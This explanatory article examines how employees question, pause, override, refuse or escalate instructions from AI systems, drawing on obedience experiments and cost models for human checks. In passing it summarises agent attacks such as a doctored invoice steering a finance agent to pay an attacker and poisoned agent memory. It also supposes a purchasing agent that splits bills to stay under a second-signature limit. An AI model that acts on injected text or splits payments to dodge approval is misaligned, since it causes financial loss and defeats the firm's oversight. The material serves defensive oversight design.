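# How people in organisations challenge instructions produced by AI systems

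## What an AI-generated instruction is and how a person can challenge it

An AI-generated instruction is an output of an AI system that tells a person in an organisation what to do, or that the organisation expects the person to act on by default. Examples are a roster from scheduling software and a payment request from a purchasing agent, which is an AI system that handles a firm's orders and invoices. An AI supervisor is a system that assigns, directs or evaluates people's work. Challenging an instruction means questioning, pausing, overriding, refusing or escalating it rather than simply carrying it out.

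In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do best, as The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* recounts, and decades of studies on dividing work between them followed in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Those studies mostly concerned an operator watching a machine. An AI-generated instruction, by contrast, often reaches an employee as an ordinary message with reasons attached, and the employee may be unable to see the system behind it.

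### From the model's output to the payment

Suppose a clerk in an accounts department finds a request in her task list from the firm's AI purchasing agent to pay a new supplier £18,400 today. The process began when an invoice arrived by email. Software passed its text to a language model, together with the agent's standing instructions and some records from the purchasing system. The model generated a sentence of justification and a structured request with a payee, an account number, an amount and a date, and ordinary software placed that request in the clerk's list. The money moves only when she presses "approve" and the bank acts on her approval.

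Something can go wrong at each of these steps, and the clerk sees only the last one. The invoice may be a forgery, the model may have misread a genuine one, or the agent may have matched it to the wrong order. Her approval also has to apply to only one amount, one recipient and one account. Otherwise, the account number could change after she approves the payment, and the money could go to an account she never saw.

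Finance departments traditionally have different people add a supplier, approve an invoice and release the money, so that no one person can do all three. An agent with access to email, procurement, accounting and payments can undo that separation by putting all the steps under one identity, according to the payments trade press article *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (PYMNTS, 2026). In a firm that sets up its agent this way, the clerk may be the only separate check left.

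### Advice, relayed decisions and directives

How the clerk can respond to the request depends on what the firm expects of her. It may want her to treat the output as advice, so the agent suggests paying and she decides. It may want her to pass on a decision the system has already made, for instance by writing to tell another supplier that the agent has rejected its bid. Or the output may be a directive, a task she must carry out unless she can give a reason not to.

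These cases follow the roles of assistant, arbiter and manager that Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, drew from interviews with 16 workers. Their test for telling advice from a directive is useful because it doesn't depend on the wording on the screen. Under this test, a system that only "recommends" is still a manager if the organisation expects people to follow it and makes them justify any departure, but it is an assistant if judging and overriding its output is a normal part of the job. A good deal of software sold as decision support therefore probably issues instructions.

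Lee and colleagues also distinguish authority, which belongs to whoever issues the decision that counts, from accountability, which falls on whoever must justify that decision or bear its consequences. A clerk who weighs an AI system's advice has both, but a clerk who relays its rejection has to answer to an angry supplier for a decision that the system made and that she perhaps cannot explain. Lee and colleagues call this accountability-authority asymmetry.

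It is not always clear whether an AI system has made a decision or given advice. Andon Labs, an AI research startup, runs a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market, where an AI agent named Luna acts as manager. In August 2026 the company announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's own staff handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, but for weeks Luna did not act on the lateness because the handbook had dropped out of its memory. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna reached the decision only after Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Andon Labs, which is the legal employer, called this Luna's decision but conceded that it had needed to remind the system to act. The decision could equally be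 described as advice that the company requested and then followed. An employee who wanted to contest the dismissal would need to know which description was right, because arguing with Luna would be pointless if the decision was the company's.

In the same case, the system failed for weeks to issue a warning. A person can challenge only an instruction that exists, so a procedure for checking instructions will not find the ones a system should have given but did not.

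### Five forms of challenge

Each form of challenge asks something different of the person who makes it and of the organisation around her.

| Form | What the person does | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks for the reason or the evidence | Minutes, before the deadline | A doubt, and someone who can answer it | Almost none |
| Pause | Holds the instruction, or the system, until someone decides | Enough slack for the delay to do no harm | Grounds for doubt, short of proof | Permission to delay, and a working hold |
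| Override | Puts her own decision in place of the system's | Enough to reach a decision | Enough to know what the right decision is | Power over the decision itself |
| Refuse | Declines to carry the instruction out | Very little | Enough to judge the act wrong or harmful | No power over the decision, but protection from punishment |
| Escalate | Passes the dispute to someone with more authority or knowledge | As long as that person takes to respond | A clear account of the doubt | A route to that person |

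Asking a question is the easiest way to challenge an instruction, and it is sometimes enough. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reports that Luna, the agent at Andon Market, dropped the planned staffing for a busy weekend, then reversed the decision after a discussion with the team. The staff could object because they exchange messages with Luna over Slack, a workplace chat service. Many scheduling systems have no such channel. Questioning the system is also a weak check, because the answer comes from the source in doubt. If the clerk asks the purchasing agent whether the new supplier is genuine, the agent may base its reply on the same forged invoice.

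Pausing an instruction requires less knowledge than overriding it. The clerk can hold the payment if she has a reason to think something may be wrong, but to override it she must know whom the firm should pay instead, or that it should pay nobody. If she refuses the instruction, the system's decision still stands, and the software may route the task to a colleague who approves it. To stop the payment itself, she has to override the instruction or pause it wherever it is sent.

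The literature on human oversight also lists such acts. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) names taking manual control, overwriting outputs, stopping the system and bringing in others such as its developers. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define intervention as correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, or retraining or redesigning the system. Both lists are written for an overseer who has authority over the system and the controls to intervene. The clerk takes instructions from the system, and for someone in her position refusal may be the only form of challenge that needs nobody's cooperation.

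According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that the people assigned to oversee them can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system in a safe state. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which experiments have repeatedly documented. These provisions cover people to whom the organisation has assigned oversight, who may not include an employee who only receives instructions from the system.

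An organisation that grants a formal power to override also has most of the practical work still to do. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the same article into questions that an organisation has to answer: when overriding is appropriate, whether the design allows it in time, whether overseers may go beyond a set of predefined exceptions, and how the system logs what they did. Gaube and colleagues add that the person needs access rights, skill, a correct grasp of the situation and willingness to act. An intervention must also be feasible, which depends on how often the job demands one and on how much effort, money and delay it involves. A clerk with full authority to override will seldom have time to use it if she has 300 requests in her list and a target for closing them by noon.

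Article 14 forbids the user of a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a public place, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. It allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement is an example of two-person approval, a rule that two people must separately consent to an action. However, when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between them.

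### Three ways an instruction can be bad

For the purposes of a check, an instruction is wrong if the organisation, knowing the relevant facts, would not want anyone to carry it out. The clerk's request could be wrong for three different reasons, and a check that works well against one can be useless against another.

The agent may have made a mistake, such as reading £1,840 as £18,400 or paying against an order that the firm had cancelled. A person can catch this by comparing the request with records that did not pass through the agent, such as the signed order and the delivery note.

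Somebody may have manipulated the system or impersonated it. In December 2025, OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of the main risks of AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces the list with incidents in which hidden text redirected an agent, false entries in an agent's memory altered its behaviour long afterwards, and forged messages between agents misdirected whole groups of them. One scenario from OWASP's guidance, retold in the security vendor Auth0's *How to fix five critical AI agent security risks*, is very close to the clerk's case. A finance assistant takes in a doctored supplier invoice and recommends an urgent payment to the attacker's bank account. A person then approves the payment, and the attack is hard to detect afterwards because the record shows a properly authorised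 transaction.

Impersonation and manipulation need different checks. If an outsider has sent the clerk a message that only looks like the agent's, she can expose it by looking for the request in the purchasing system. If the agent really issued the request after reading a doctored invoice, she will find it there and it will look genuine. In that case, it helps to do a second-channel check on the supplier, confirming the instruction through contact details that did not come from the instruction. For an established supplier, she can ring the number on file. A new supplier has no number on file, and a number on the invoice can't be trusted, so she would do better to ask the colleague who supposedly placed the order.

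Finally, the system may be pursuing an aim that its owners did not set. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give this a separate entry, "rogue agents", for agents that have shown misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. Their post illustrates each kind of failure with incidents but does not estimate how common each kind is. Suppose the purchasing agent has come to favour whatever clears invoices fastest, so it splits large bills into parts below the amount that requires a second signature. Every request is genuine and its figures match a real delivery, so a clerk who checks requests one at a time will find nothing wrong. Somebody has to compare the pattern across many instructions with what the firm asked the agent to do, and should not rely on the agent's own account of its reasons.

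These causes can look identical to the clerk, who sees a new supplier, a large sum and a payment due today. She can pause the payment without knowing the cause, but the firm must know it before releasing the payment or letting the agent issue the next request.

### Four outcomes, and three rates

A reviewer is the person assigned to check an instruction before or after it takes effect. Any check can end in four ways: the reviewer accepts a sound instruction, rejects a sound instruction, accepts a wrong instruction, or rejects a wrong instruction. Questions, pauses and escalations delay the outcome but don't add a fifth. For example, a payment that a clerk holds for an hour and then releases counts as accepted.

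The worked examples from here on use an invented firm and invented figures. The firm's AI system issues 2,000 instructions a week, of which 40 (2%) are wrong and 1,960 are sound. Its reviewers stop 32 of the wrong instructions and, by mistake, 98 of the sound ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound instructions | 1,862 | 98 | 1,960 |
| Wrong instructions | 8 | 32 | 40 |
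| All instructions | 1,870 | 130 | 2,000 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- The catch rate is the share of wrong instructions that the reviewers stop: 32 of 40, or 80%.
- The false rejection rate is the share of sound instructions that they stop: 98 of 1,960, or 5%.
- The override rate is the share of all instructions that they reject or change, rightly or wrongly: 130 of 2,000, or 6.5%.

The override rate counts refusals as well as overrides in the narrow sense. It is an average of the other two rates, weighted by how common wrong and sound instructions are:

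override rate = (0.02 × catch rate) + (0.98 × false rejection rate)

Because most instructions are sound, false rejections account for 4.9 of the 6.5 percentage points here, and catches for only 1.6. The override rate is therefore a very poor measure of whether the check works. Reviewers who rejected 130 instructions a week at random would have the same override rate, but on average they would stop between two and three of the 40 wrong ones.

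Overall accuracy is even more misleading. Reviewers who approved everything without reading it would be right about 98% of instructions. The reviewers in the table are right about 94.7% (1,894 of 2,000), but they prevent 32 mistakes a week that the others would let through. Whether preventing those 32 mistakes is worth 98 needless rejections depends on how much each mistake and each delay costs the firm.

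Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a model from the psychology of perception in which a person gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. On this model, reviewers can catch more wrong instructions by becoming more suspicious, but they will also reject more of the sound ones. To avoid that side effect, they need better cues or more skill in reading them, and an order to "be more vigilant" provides neither.

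The firm can get its override rate from its log. The catch rate is harder to obtain because it depends on how many wrong instructions the reviewers missed. Some will surface later as complaints or missing money, and others never will. The firm can instead run a seeded test, placing known wrong instructions in the normal flow and counting how many the reviewers stop.

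## How often people refuse an instruction from an AI system

Researchers usually study this by giving two groups the same instruction, attributed to an AI system for one group and to a person for the other. In most of these experiments, people complied somewhat less with the AI system. The gap tends to be small, and it did not appear in a test with 977 people in December 2025. Many people obeyed whether the supervisor was an AI system or a person, even when the instruction was unfair or had no purpose.

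### Measuring how far a person gives way

Some researchers record only whether a person obeys an instruction. Others measure adherence, which is how far the person moves from their first choice towards the supervisor's instruction. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) measured adherence in four online experiments with 1,701 participants in total, reported in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*.

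In their first experiment, each participant plays a human resources officer at a firm in financial trouble and has to recommend a pay cut of between $0 and $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a 28-year-old assistant who earns $38,500 and is the single parent of a two-year-old. After the participant names a figure, the officer's supervisor writes that a single parent will probably be absent more than the average employee, so the cut should be larger than average, at $4,151. The participant then gives a final figure. The researchers deliberately left out any information about the quality of Williams's work, so single parenthood is the only ground for the larger cut.

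For one group the supervisor was CompNet, an AI program, and for the other it was Alex Davie, a senior human resources specialist. Both groups read that the supervisor decided on their evaluations, promotions and pay rises, so that they would take the message as an order and not as advice. The researchers then calculated:

adherence = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (instruction − first choice)

Suppose a participant first chooses a cut of $500 and ends at $1,413. She has moved $913 of the $3,651 between her first choice and the instructed amount, so her adherence is 913 ÷ 3,651, or 0.25. A score of 0 means she kept her first choice, and a score of 1 means she carried out the instruction in full. If she makes the cut smaller instead, her score is negative.

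An average score of 0.25 doesn't show how many people refused, because it could mean that everyone moved a quarter of the way, or that a quarter of the participants obeyed in full and the rest ignored the instruction. The score also doesn't show where people started. Someone who proposed a $4,000 cut before hearing from the supervisor, and then kept to it, scores 0, although she treated Williams far worse than the participant who ended at $1,413.

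### When somebody else bears the harm

All four experiments involved an instruction to treat a single parent worse because of being a single parent. The mean adherence scores were:

| Experiment | Participants | AI supervisor | Human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: written order to cut pay | 491 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 2: spoken order to cut pay | 443 | 0.27 (limited AI); 0.27 (powerful AI with emotions) | 0.37 |
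| 3: spoken order to cut pay | 447 | 0.27 | 0.26 (unempathetic, poor planner); 0.42 (empathetic, good planner) |
| 4: order to give a partner a low bonus | 320 | 0.29 | 0.40 |

Based on the averages in the first experiment, someone who began with a $500 cut would end with one of about $1,376 under the AI supervisor and $1,632 under the human one. The AI supervisor's order therefore still added almost $900 to the cut. The difference between the supervisors is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much individuals vary), so the two groups overlapped heavily.

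To find out who resists, Lanz and colleagues also used a machine-learning method to estimate, from the answers of similar people, how each participant would have responded to the other supervisor. They estimated that 90.2% of participants would have adhered less to the AI supervisor than to the human one. The estimated gap was especially wide among people who usually obey their bosses without dissent. It was also wider among older and more experienced workers and among those who expected AI to do good in future. The staff who are most obedient to a manager may therefore not be the most obedient to software. But the analysis was exploratory, used a single sample, and did not observe anyone under both supervisors.

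The fourth experiment tested whether the gap would persist when real money seemed to be at stake. The researchers paired participants and let them chat for a few seconds. Each participant then saw a profile, supposedly her partner's, of an unemployed single parent with a child under three, and recommended a bonus of up to 100 cents based on how well she expected the partner to do in a concentration task. The supervisor replied by chat that single parents of young children are often tired or distracted, and said the right bonus was 8 cents. Adherence averaged 0.29 under the AI supervisor and 0.40 under the human one. Nobody lost money, because the profile was invented and everyone received the same payment.

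This is the best evidence of the four that the gap exists outside imagined situations, but it does not measure obedience alone. Participants could earn up to 20 cents by correctly predicting their partner's performance, and the supervisor's message contained a prediction, so participants who wanted the money had a reason to move towards 8 cents even if they felt no duty to obey. The human supervisor also cited previous experience, whereas the AI supervisor cited data, so some participants may have found the human's prediction more believable.

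In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the classic experiments on harmful orders. An experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of his conditions, with 740 participants, and found that 43.6% went on to the maximum voltage. The rate varied widely between conditions, depending partly on how legitimate and how directive the experimenter was, how close the participant was to the victim, and whether other people pressed the participant to disobey.

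A milder version of Milgram's experiment, which stops at 150 volts, produces more obedience. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports a baseline condition in which 36 of 40 participants pressed all ten switches. In 2023, members of the same research group ran a Milgram experiment with a robot in the experimenter's place. Obedience was 90% whether a robot or a person gave the orders. The prospect of harming someone therefore does not reliably make people resist a machine more than they resist a person. A laboratory may put so much pressure on participants that it hardly matters who supervises them, and participants may also see the robot as having the authority of the scientists who evidently installed it.

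### When the person who obeys bears the cost

*AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026) removes the victim and makes obedience cost the participant money. In its "coins task", a participant sees 20 coins on a screen, and one disappears every second. She can press "Stop" at any time and earn ten cents for each coin left. A rule tells her to wait until a minus sign on the screen changes to a plus, which happens after 12 seconds, though she does not know this in advance. She earns $2 if she stops at once and at most 80 cents if she follows the rule. There is no penalty for breaking the rule, and following it benefits nobody.

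The participants were 977 Americans on Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. Some read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and others that another Prolific user had. Both claims had some basis, because ChatGPT chose to impose the rule in 45 of 100 separate chats, as did 28.2% of the people asked in a pilot. The bonus came from one of four tasks drawn at random, so disobedience paid off only if the coin task was drawn.

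About 36% of participants refused to follow the rule, whether it came from ChatGPT (64.3% followed it) or a person (63.9% followed it). Suri and colleagues had predicted more obedience to the person. Because a small sample can hide a real difference, they also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a gap big enough to matter. They had set the limit at 6.7 percentage points, and the plausible range for the gap lay inside it. People may still obey one source a few points more often than the other, but a gap of ten points is very unlikely in this task.

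In the ChatGPT group, 34.9% of participants chose to comply however few others would disapprove of a violation, apparently because they follow rules on principle, while 17.7% chose never to comply. Many of the rest were guided by what others thought. When at most a fifth of other participants disapproved of breaking ChatGPT's rule, 44% would follow it, and when more than four-fifths disapproved, 74% would. The figures for the person's rule were 44% and 80%. In this task, the expected opinion of other people made a difference of at least 30 percentage points, while the identity of the rule setter made almost none. If workplaces are similar, whether colleagues regard refusal as normal could matter more than whether an instruction is attributed to a manager or an AI system.

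The researchers also measured how close people felt to the rule setter. Participants adjusted the overlap between two circles, representing themselves and the rule setter, on a scale from 1 (none) to 11 (almost complete). The average was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for a fellow Prolific user. When participants were asked what they would do given how others behaved or what others thought, each extra point of closeness was associated with about two percentage points more compliance.

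When ChatGPT set the rule in the coins task, 66.8% of the half who felt closer to it obeyed, compared with 61.7% of the half who felt more distant. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers measured closeness after the task and did not try to change it, so the experiment cannot show that feeling close to an AI system makes people obey it.

Obeying an instruction can also be boring. Psychologists at SWPS University in Poland asked people to change the extensions of computer files, one after another, supervised by either a person or a humanoid robot called Pepper. The supervisor urged participants to continue if they paused for more than ten seconds or otherwise seemed reluctant. Of those supervised by the robot, 63% obeyed, compared with 75% of those supervised by a person. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the university's account of it gives neither the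 number of participants nor a significance test, so it is unclear whether chance could explain the 12-point gap.

People also did less work for the robot. They changed 224 files on average, compared with 355 for the human supervisor, and took an average of 82 seconds per file instead of 23. A few participants who almost stopped working probably inflated the 82-second average, since 224 files at that pace would take more than five hours. Working slowly can be a response to an unwelcome instruction, but an organisation that counts only open refusals will miss it. It does not count as a challenge, because the instruction remains in force and nobody learns what the objection was.

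Researchers at the University of Manitoba, who devised the file task in 2013, had found a much wider gap. In their experiment, 86% of participants obeyed a person until the time ran out, compared with 46% who obeyed a small humanoid robot. In later tests, 38% obeyed a disc-shaped robot and 50% obeyed a machine resembling a computer server. A human-like body therefore did little to make people more obedient to the machine, although the groups were small.

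Other robot experiments also had mixed results. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews several of them. In one, people were more likely to comply with a robot they thought had greater authority than the experimenter. In another, which paired each participant with a person and a robot, the one with authority had more influence. But people were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot and may not have accepted that it had the right to punish.

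### Authority and perceived mind

The burden of obeying affects how many people obey, but by itself it can't explain why more people obey a human than a machine, because the burden is the same in both cases. Harm to a third party is a poor explanation too, because the difference appeared in the tedious file task but not in the Milgram experiment with a robot.

A more promising explanation is that the studies compared the machine with different kinds of people. The coins task used a stranger with no power over the participant, the pay-cut experiments used a boss, and the file tasks used an experimenter in the room. People may resist an AI system more than a person when the person has a recognised position that the system lacks. When neither has one, people may be responding to the rule itself. Nobody has yet tested this by having a participant's real manager and the software that schedules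 her work issue the same coins rule.

Lanz and colleagues favour an explanation based on perceived mind, which is how far people believe someone or something can think, plan and feel emotions. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI supervisor much lower on this, and those who rated their supervisor higher adhered more. This correlation is weak evidence, so the researchers next tried to change perceived mind directly.

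In the second experiment, participants were told that one AI supervisor had low computing power and no emotions, and it spoke in a robotic voice. They were told that another was powerful and capable of emotion, and it had a human name and a human-like voice. Participants credited the second AI supervisor with more of a mind than the first, but less than a person. Their adherence was 0.27 for both AI supervisors and 0.37 for the person.

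The third experiment varied the human supervisor instead. One version of Alex Davie had trouble feeling compassion and planning, and the other was strong at both. Adherence was 0.26 for the first and 0.42 for the second, a larger gap than any between a human and an AI supervisor in the four experiments. People obeyed the weaker human supervisor no more than they obeyed CompNet, although they thought he had more of a mind.

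Perceived mind may therefore matter, but adherence doesn't simply rise with it. Lanz and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a human supervisor than of a machine, and stop obeying him when he falls short. A simpler explanation may be that participants doubted the judgement of a manager who cannot plan or feel compassion, and so discounted his order. The researchers also suggest that participants may have assumed the human supervisor knew something about Williams from personal contact that would justify the larger cut, which they could hardly have assumed about a computer program.

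### Fear of being judged

People may also follow a supervisor's order because they worry about what the supervisor will think of them. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024) tested this idea in six experiments, reported in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*. They asked participants to imagine that an AI or a human supervisor had advised them to volunteer, give money or walk for charity, and scored the responses with the same formula that Lanz and colleagues used.

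In one experiment, employees could give up to 832 weekend hours a year to environmental work, and a human or AI supervisor recommended 416. Adherence averaged 0.67 for the human supervisor and 0.34 for the AI. However, scores in the AI group varied widely, and the difference was no longer clearly significant once the researchers adjusted for age, gender and familiarity with AI. The later experiments are more convincing. Adherence averaged 0.64 for the human and 0.45 for the AI when a company encouraged staff to walk for a disability charity, and 0.72 and 0.47 when a colleague's child needed heart surgery.

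To test the explanation, Xu and colleagues varied how much participants had to fear from the supervisor's judgement. Some read that the supervisor would evaluate everything they said and did, including their donation to an earthquake appeal, and would write a personal report. Others read that the supervisor would evaluate only their work performance, not the donation. Under full evaluation, adherence was 0.72 for the human supervisor and 0.50 for the AI. When the donation was not evaluated, average adherence dropped to 0.26, with no significant difference between the two supervisors.

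This is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers manipulated the supposed cause. It also fits the coins task, in which people obeyed ChatGPT and the stranger to the same extent and neither could reward or punish them. However, fear of being judged is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment, Xu and colleagues estimated that it accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.35 gap. Perceived mind as a whole did not account for the gap in that experiment, though the perceived ability to think and communicate accounted for a little of it.

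They also found that a more human-like presentation increased adherence. Adherence was 0.62 for an AI supervisor that introduced itself in the first person as "Archie", 0.42 for one that the text described in the third person as "Algorithm CyBer", and 0.72 for a human supervisor. This seems inconsistent with the pay-cut experiments, where a human name and voice made no difference. A friendly manner may influence people when a request is decent but not when it is plainly unfair, though this is a guess because the two teams used different tasks and descriptions.

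Together, the pay-cut and charity results suggest that people give less weight to an AI supervisor's instructions in general, not that they become better at telling which ones are bad. Reviewers who behaved like this at work would reject more sound instructions along with the wrong ones. The charity experiments cannot provide a catch rate or a false rejection rate, because no participant received a mixture of sound and wrong instructions.

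### What online participants do not risk

Most participants in the pay-cut experiments earned a dollar for taking part. The description of their supervisor mentioned promotions and pay rises, but they knew that CompNet could not deny them either. An employee whose shifts depend on an AI supervisor's ratings has much more to fear. Staff at Andon Market have seen a colleague lose their job in what the owner called Luna's decision. They may fear being judged by software as much as being judged by a person. If so, the gap found in the experiments could shrink or disappear for them.

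Real consequences can also make people more likely to refuse. A human resources officer who cuts someone's pay for being a single parent may face a complaint, a lawsuit or her colleagues' anger, none of which a participant in an online experiment faces. The experiments therefore do not show whether employees would obey more or less than participants do.

The scenarios also make the fault unusually easy to see. The supervisor in the pay-cut scenario openly gives single parenthood as its reason, whereas a clerk who receives a payment request based on a forged invoice gets no such sign. The adherence scores therefore measure how people respond to an order that most would recognise as unfair, and provide little evidence of how many hidden errors a reviewer would stop.

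Asking participants for a first choice may also make them more likely to disagree. A participant who has already typed $500 can see exactly how far the order differs from her own judgement, and she may want to stay consistent with that judgement. Most software shows an employee the system's figure before she has formed a view. She then has no first choice to defend, so a procedure that relies on her to disagree may get less disagreement than the experiments suggest.

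The participants also did not have to deal with the same supervisor day after day. Lanz and colleagues note that resistance to AI may fade with familiarity. Their work appeared in March 2023, and many more people had used a chatbot by the time of the coins experiment in December 2025. Growing familiarity could be one reason the later experiment found no gap, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. Xu and colleagues add that they measured only what people said they would do, and that people may overstate their generosity when it costs them nothing.

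### Override rates in working organisations

Workplace records avoid some of these problems because they cover people who have real jobs and are accountable for real cases. However, the best-known figures are old and come from systems much simpler than today's AI agents. They are also override rates rather than adherence scores.

In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings from clinical software, such as alerts that a new prescription may react badly with a drug the patient already takes. From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change a person's profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. In Catalonia, prison staff use a tool called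 RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend or become violent. According to press reports in 2021, staff departed from its result in about 3% of cases.

These rates range from below 1% to 96%, a far wider range than the gap between human and AI supervisors in any of the experiments. Differences in effort probably explain part of this variation. Dismissing a warning is easy for a doctor because she carries on with the prescription she had already decided to write. A job centre clerk or a prison officer had to depart from a result the software had already produced, and might later have to defend the change. A low rate could also mean that the software was usually right, and a high rate that most warnings were irrelevant.

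## Choosing which instructions a person must check

A doctor who sees mostly irrelevant warnings may learn to dismiss them all, and staff who have to check every AI-generated instruction may likewise stop checking carefully. An organisation therefore has to choose which instructions a person will check, and whether to check them before or after they take effect.

### Approval, delay, sampling or no check

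The strictest option is to require a reviewer's approval before an instruction takes effect. The organisation can instead announce the instructed act and delay it for a fixed time, during which anyone may object. It can also let instructions take effect and have a reviewer examine a sample afterwards, or leave them unchecked.

| Check | Reversibility | Size of loss | Novelty | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
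| Approval before the act | Hard to undo | Large | New kind of instruction, or new recipient | Can wait for a reviewer |
| Delay with a right to object | Easy to cancel beforehand, hard to undo later | Moderate | Familiar enough for staff to spot a fault | Can wait for a fixed time |
| Sampling afterwards | Mostly reversible | Small each time, but adds up | Established, though errors may creep in | Must take effect at once |
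| No check | Easy to undo | Trivial | Long record of sound instructions | Must take effect at once |

Approval and delay differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the clerk is ill, a payment that needs her approval stays in her list, but a payment on hold until four o'clock goes out anyway. A delay therefore protects the firm only if someone who would recognise the fault sees the instruction in time and can stop it. This is quite likely with a draft roster, because employees look at their own shifts and know when they are on leave, but unlikely with a payment to a supplier that only one clerk deals with.

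Sampling happens too late to prevent losses from the instructions reviewed, although the firm may recover some of the money. It is mainly useful for finding faults that would otherwise recur. In the invented firm, 2% of the 2,000 weekly instructions are wrong. Suppose reviewers examine 200 instructions at random and recognise 60% of the wrong ones they see. They will find 2.4 a week on average, with about a 91% chance of finding at least one. But they have only a 6% chance of finding a single fraudulent payment, because it has a 10% chance of being sampled and a 60% chance of being recognised if it is.

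When a kind of instruction is new, the firm has no record of how often the system gets it wrong. It can start by having a person approve every instruction, then move to checking a sample as results accumulate. If reviewers who catch 60% of faulty instructions examine 300 and find no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1.7% are faulty. That error rate may be acceptable for stationery orders but not for large bank transfers.

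The hardest cases are both irreversible and urgent. A reviewer with three seconds to check an instruction can do little more than approve it. The column in The Straits Times gives a military example, in which AI systems shorten the time from finding a target to striking it from hours to minutes or seconds. It warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than no human control. Where there is no time for a real check, the organisation can limit what the system can order, for instance with a daily cap on payments or a fixed list of recipients.

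### When a check pays

A check saves money only when the instruction is wrong and the reviewer catches the error. If an instruction has probability p of being wrong, the reviewer catches a fraction d of wrong instructions, and a wrong instruction costs L, then each check saves p·d·L on average.

The cost of the check itself, c, arises whether the instruction is sound or wrong. There is also a chance of 1 − p that the instruction is sound, and in that case the reviewer may still reject it. If the false rejection rate is f and each false rejection costs D, this adds an average of (1 − p)·f·D. The check therefore pays when:

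p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·D

Dividing both sides by p·d gives the smallest loss that justifies a check:

L > [c + (1 − p)·f·D] ÷ (p·d)

Suppose p is 2%, the catch rate is 60% (more cautious than the 80% in the earlier table), each check costs £6, the false rejection rate is 5% and each false rejection costs £40. The right-hand side is then (£6 + 0.98 × 0.05 × £40) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or £7.96 ÷ 0.012, so checking pays when the loss exceeds about £663.

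Checking all 2,000 instructions in a week costs £12,000, and 98 false rejections at £40 each add £3,920, for a total of £15,920. The reviewers stop 24 of the 40 wrong instructions, so each one they stop costs the firm about £663. If a typical mistake costs £200, the firm would lose less money by letting the mistakes happen.

The clerk's request to pay a new supplier £18,400 is far above the threshold. Even at the average error rate, checking it saves £221 on average and costs about £8. A new supplier also makes an error more likely. The threshold varies greatly with p:

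| Instruction (invented error rates) | Chance it is wrong | Checking pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to a new supplier | 10% | £130 |
| Average instruction | 2% | £663 |
| Repeat payment that matches a signed order | 0.1% | £13,330 |

A single limit for all payments would therefore waste time on routine bills and miss risky small ones.

A firm should also compare approval with a delay, not just with no check at all, because a delay may give some of the benefit for less money. Suppose holding an instruction for an hour costs 50p on average, and staff object to 15% of the wrong instructions and 1% of the sound ones. The delay is then worthwhile when a wrong instruction would cost the firm more than about £297. Approval catches four times as many errors but costs more, and becomes the better choice only above about £785. With these figures, the firm should use a delay for losses between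 £297 and £785, even though approval would be better than no check from £663.

The rule can also show when a second reviewer is worthwhile. Once one reviewer has passed an instruction, the chance that it is wrong falls from 2% to about 0.85%. A second check with the same costs and catch rate pays only when the loss exceeds about £1,560. This assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error. In practice, the second check may be worth less, because both reviewers may miss the same well-made forgery or each may rely on the other.

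These calculations are only as accurate as the estimates they use. The firm can measure d with a seeded test, but p changes whenever the supplier updates the AI system or a fraudster discovers a new trick. A fraudster who learns that nobody checks payments below £663 will ask for £650. Even without fraud, an agent that splits bills to clear them faster can keep each payment below the limit. The firm should therefore apply the limit to the running total for each recipient and check a random sample of the payments below it.

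L also has to include other people's losses, which don't appear in the firm's accounts. If an AI supervisor wrongly cuts an employee's pay by $4,151, the firm saves money and the employee bears the loss. A firm that counts only its own losses will conclude that such an instruction needs no check. The law requires human oversight of some systems regardless of the result of this calculation.

### The hours available for checking

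Checking 2,000 instructions a week at six minutes each takes 200 hours. This fills the 40-hour weeks of five reviewers and leaves no time for following up doubts, training or covering for colleagues on holiday. If only a quarter of the instructions are worth checking, the work takes 50 hours.

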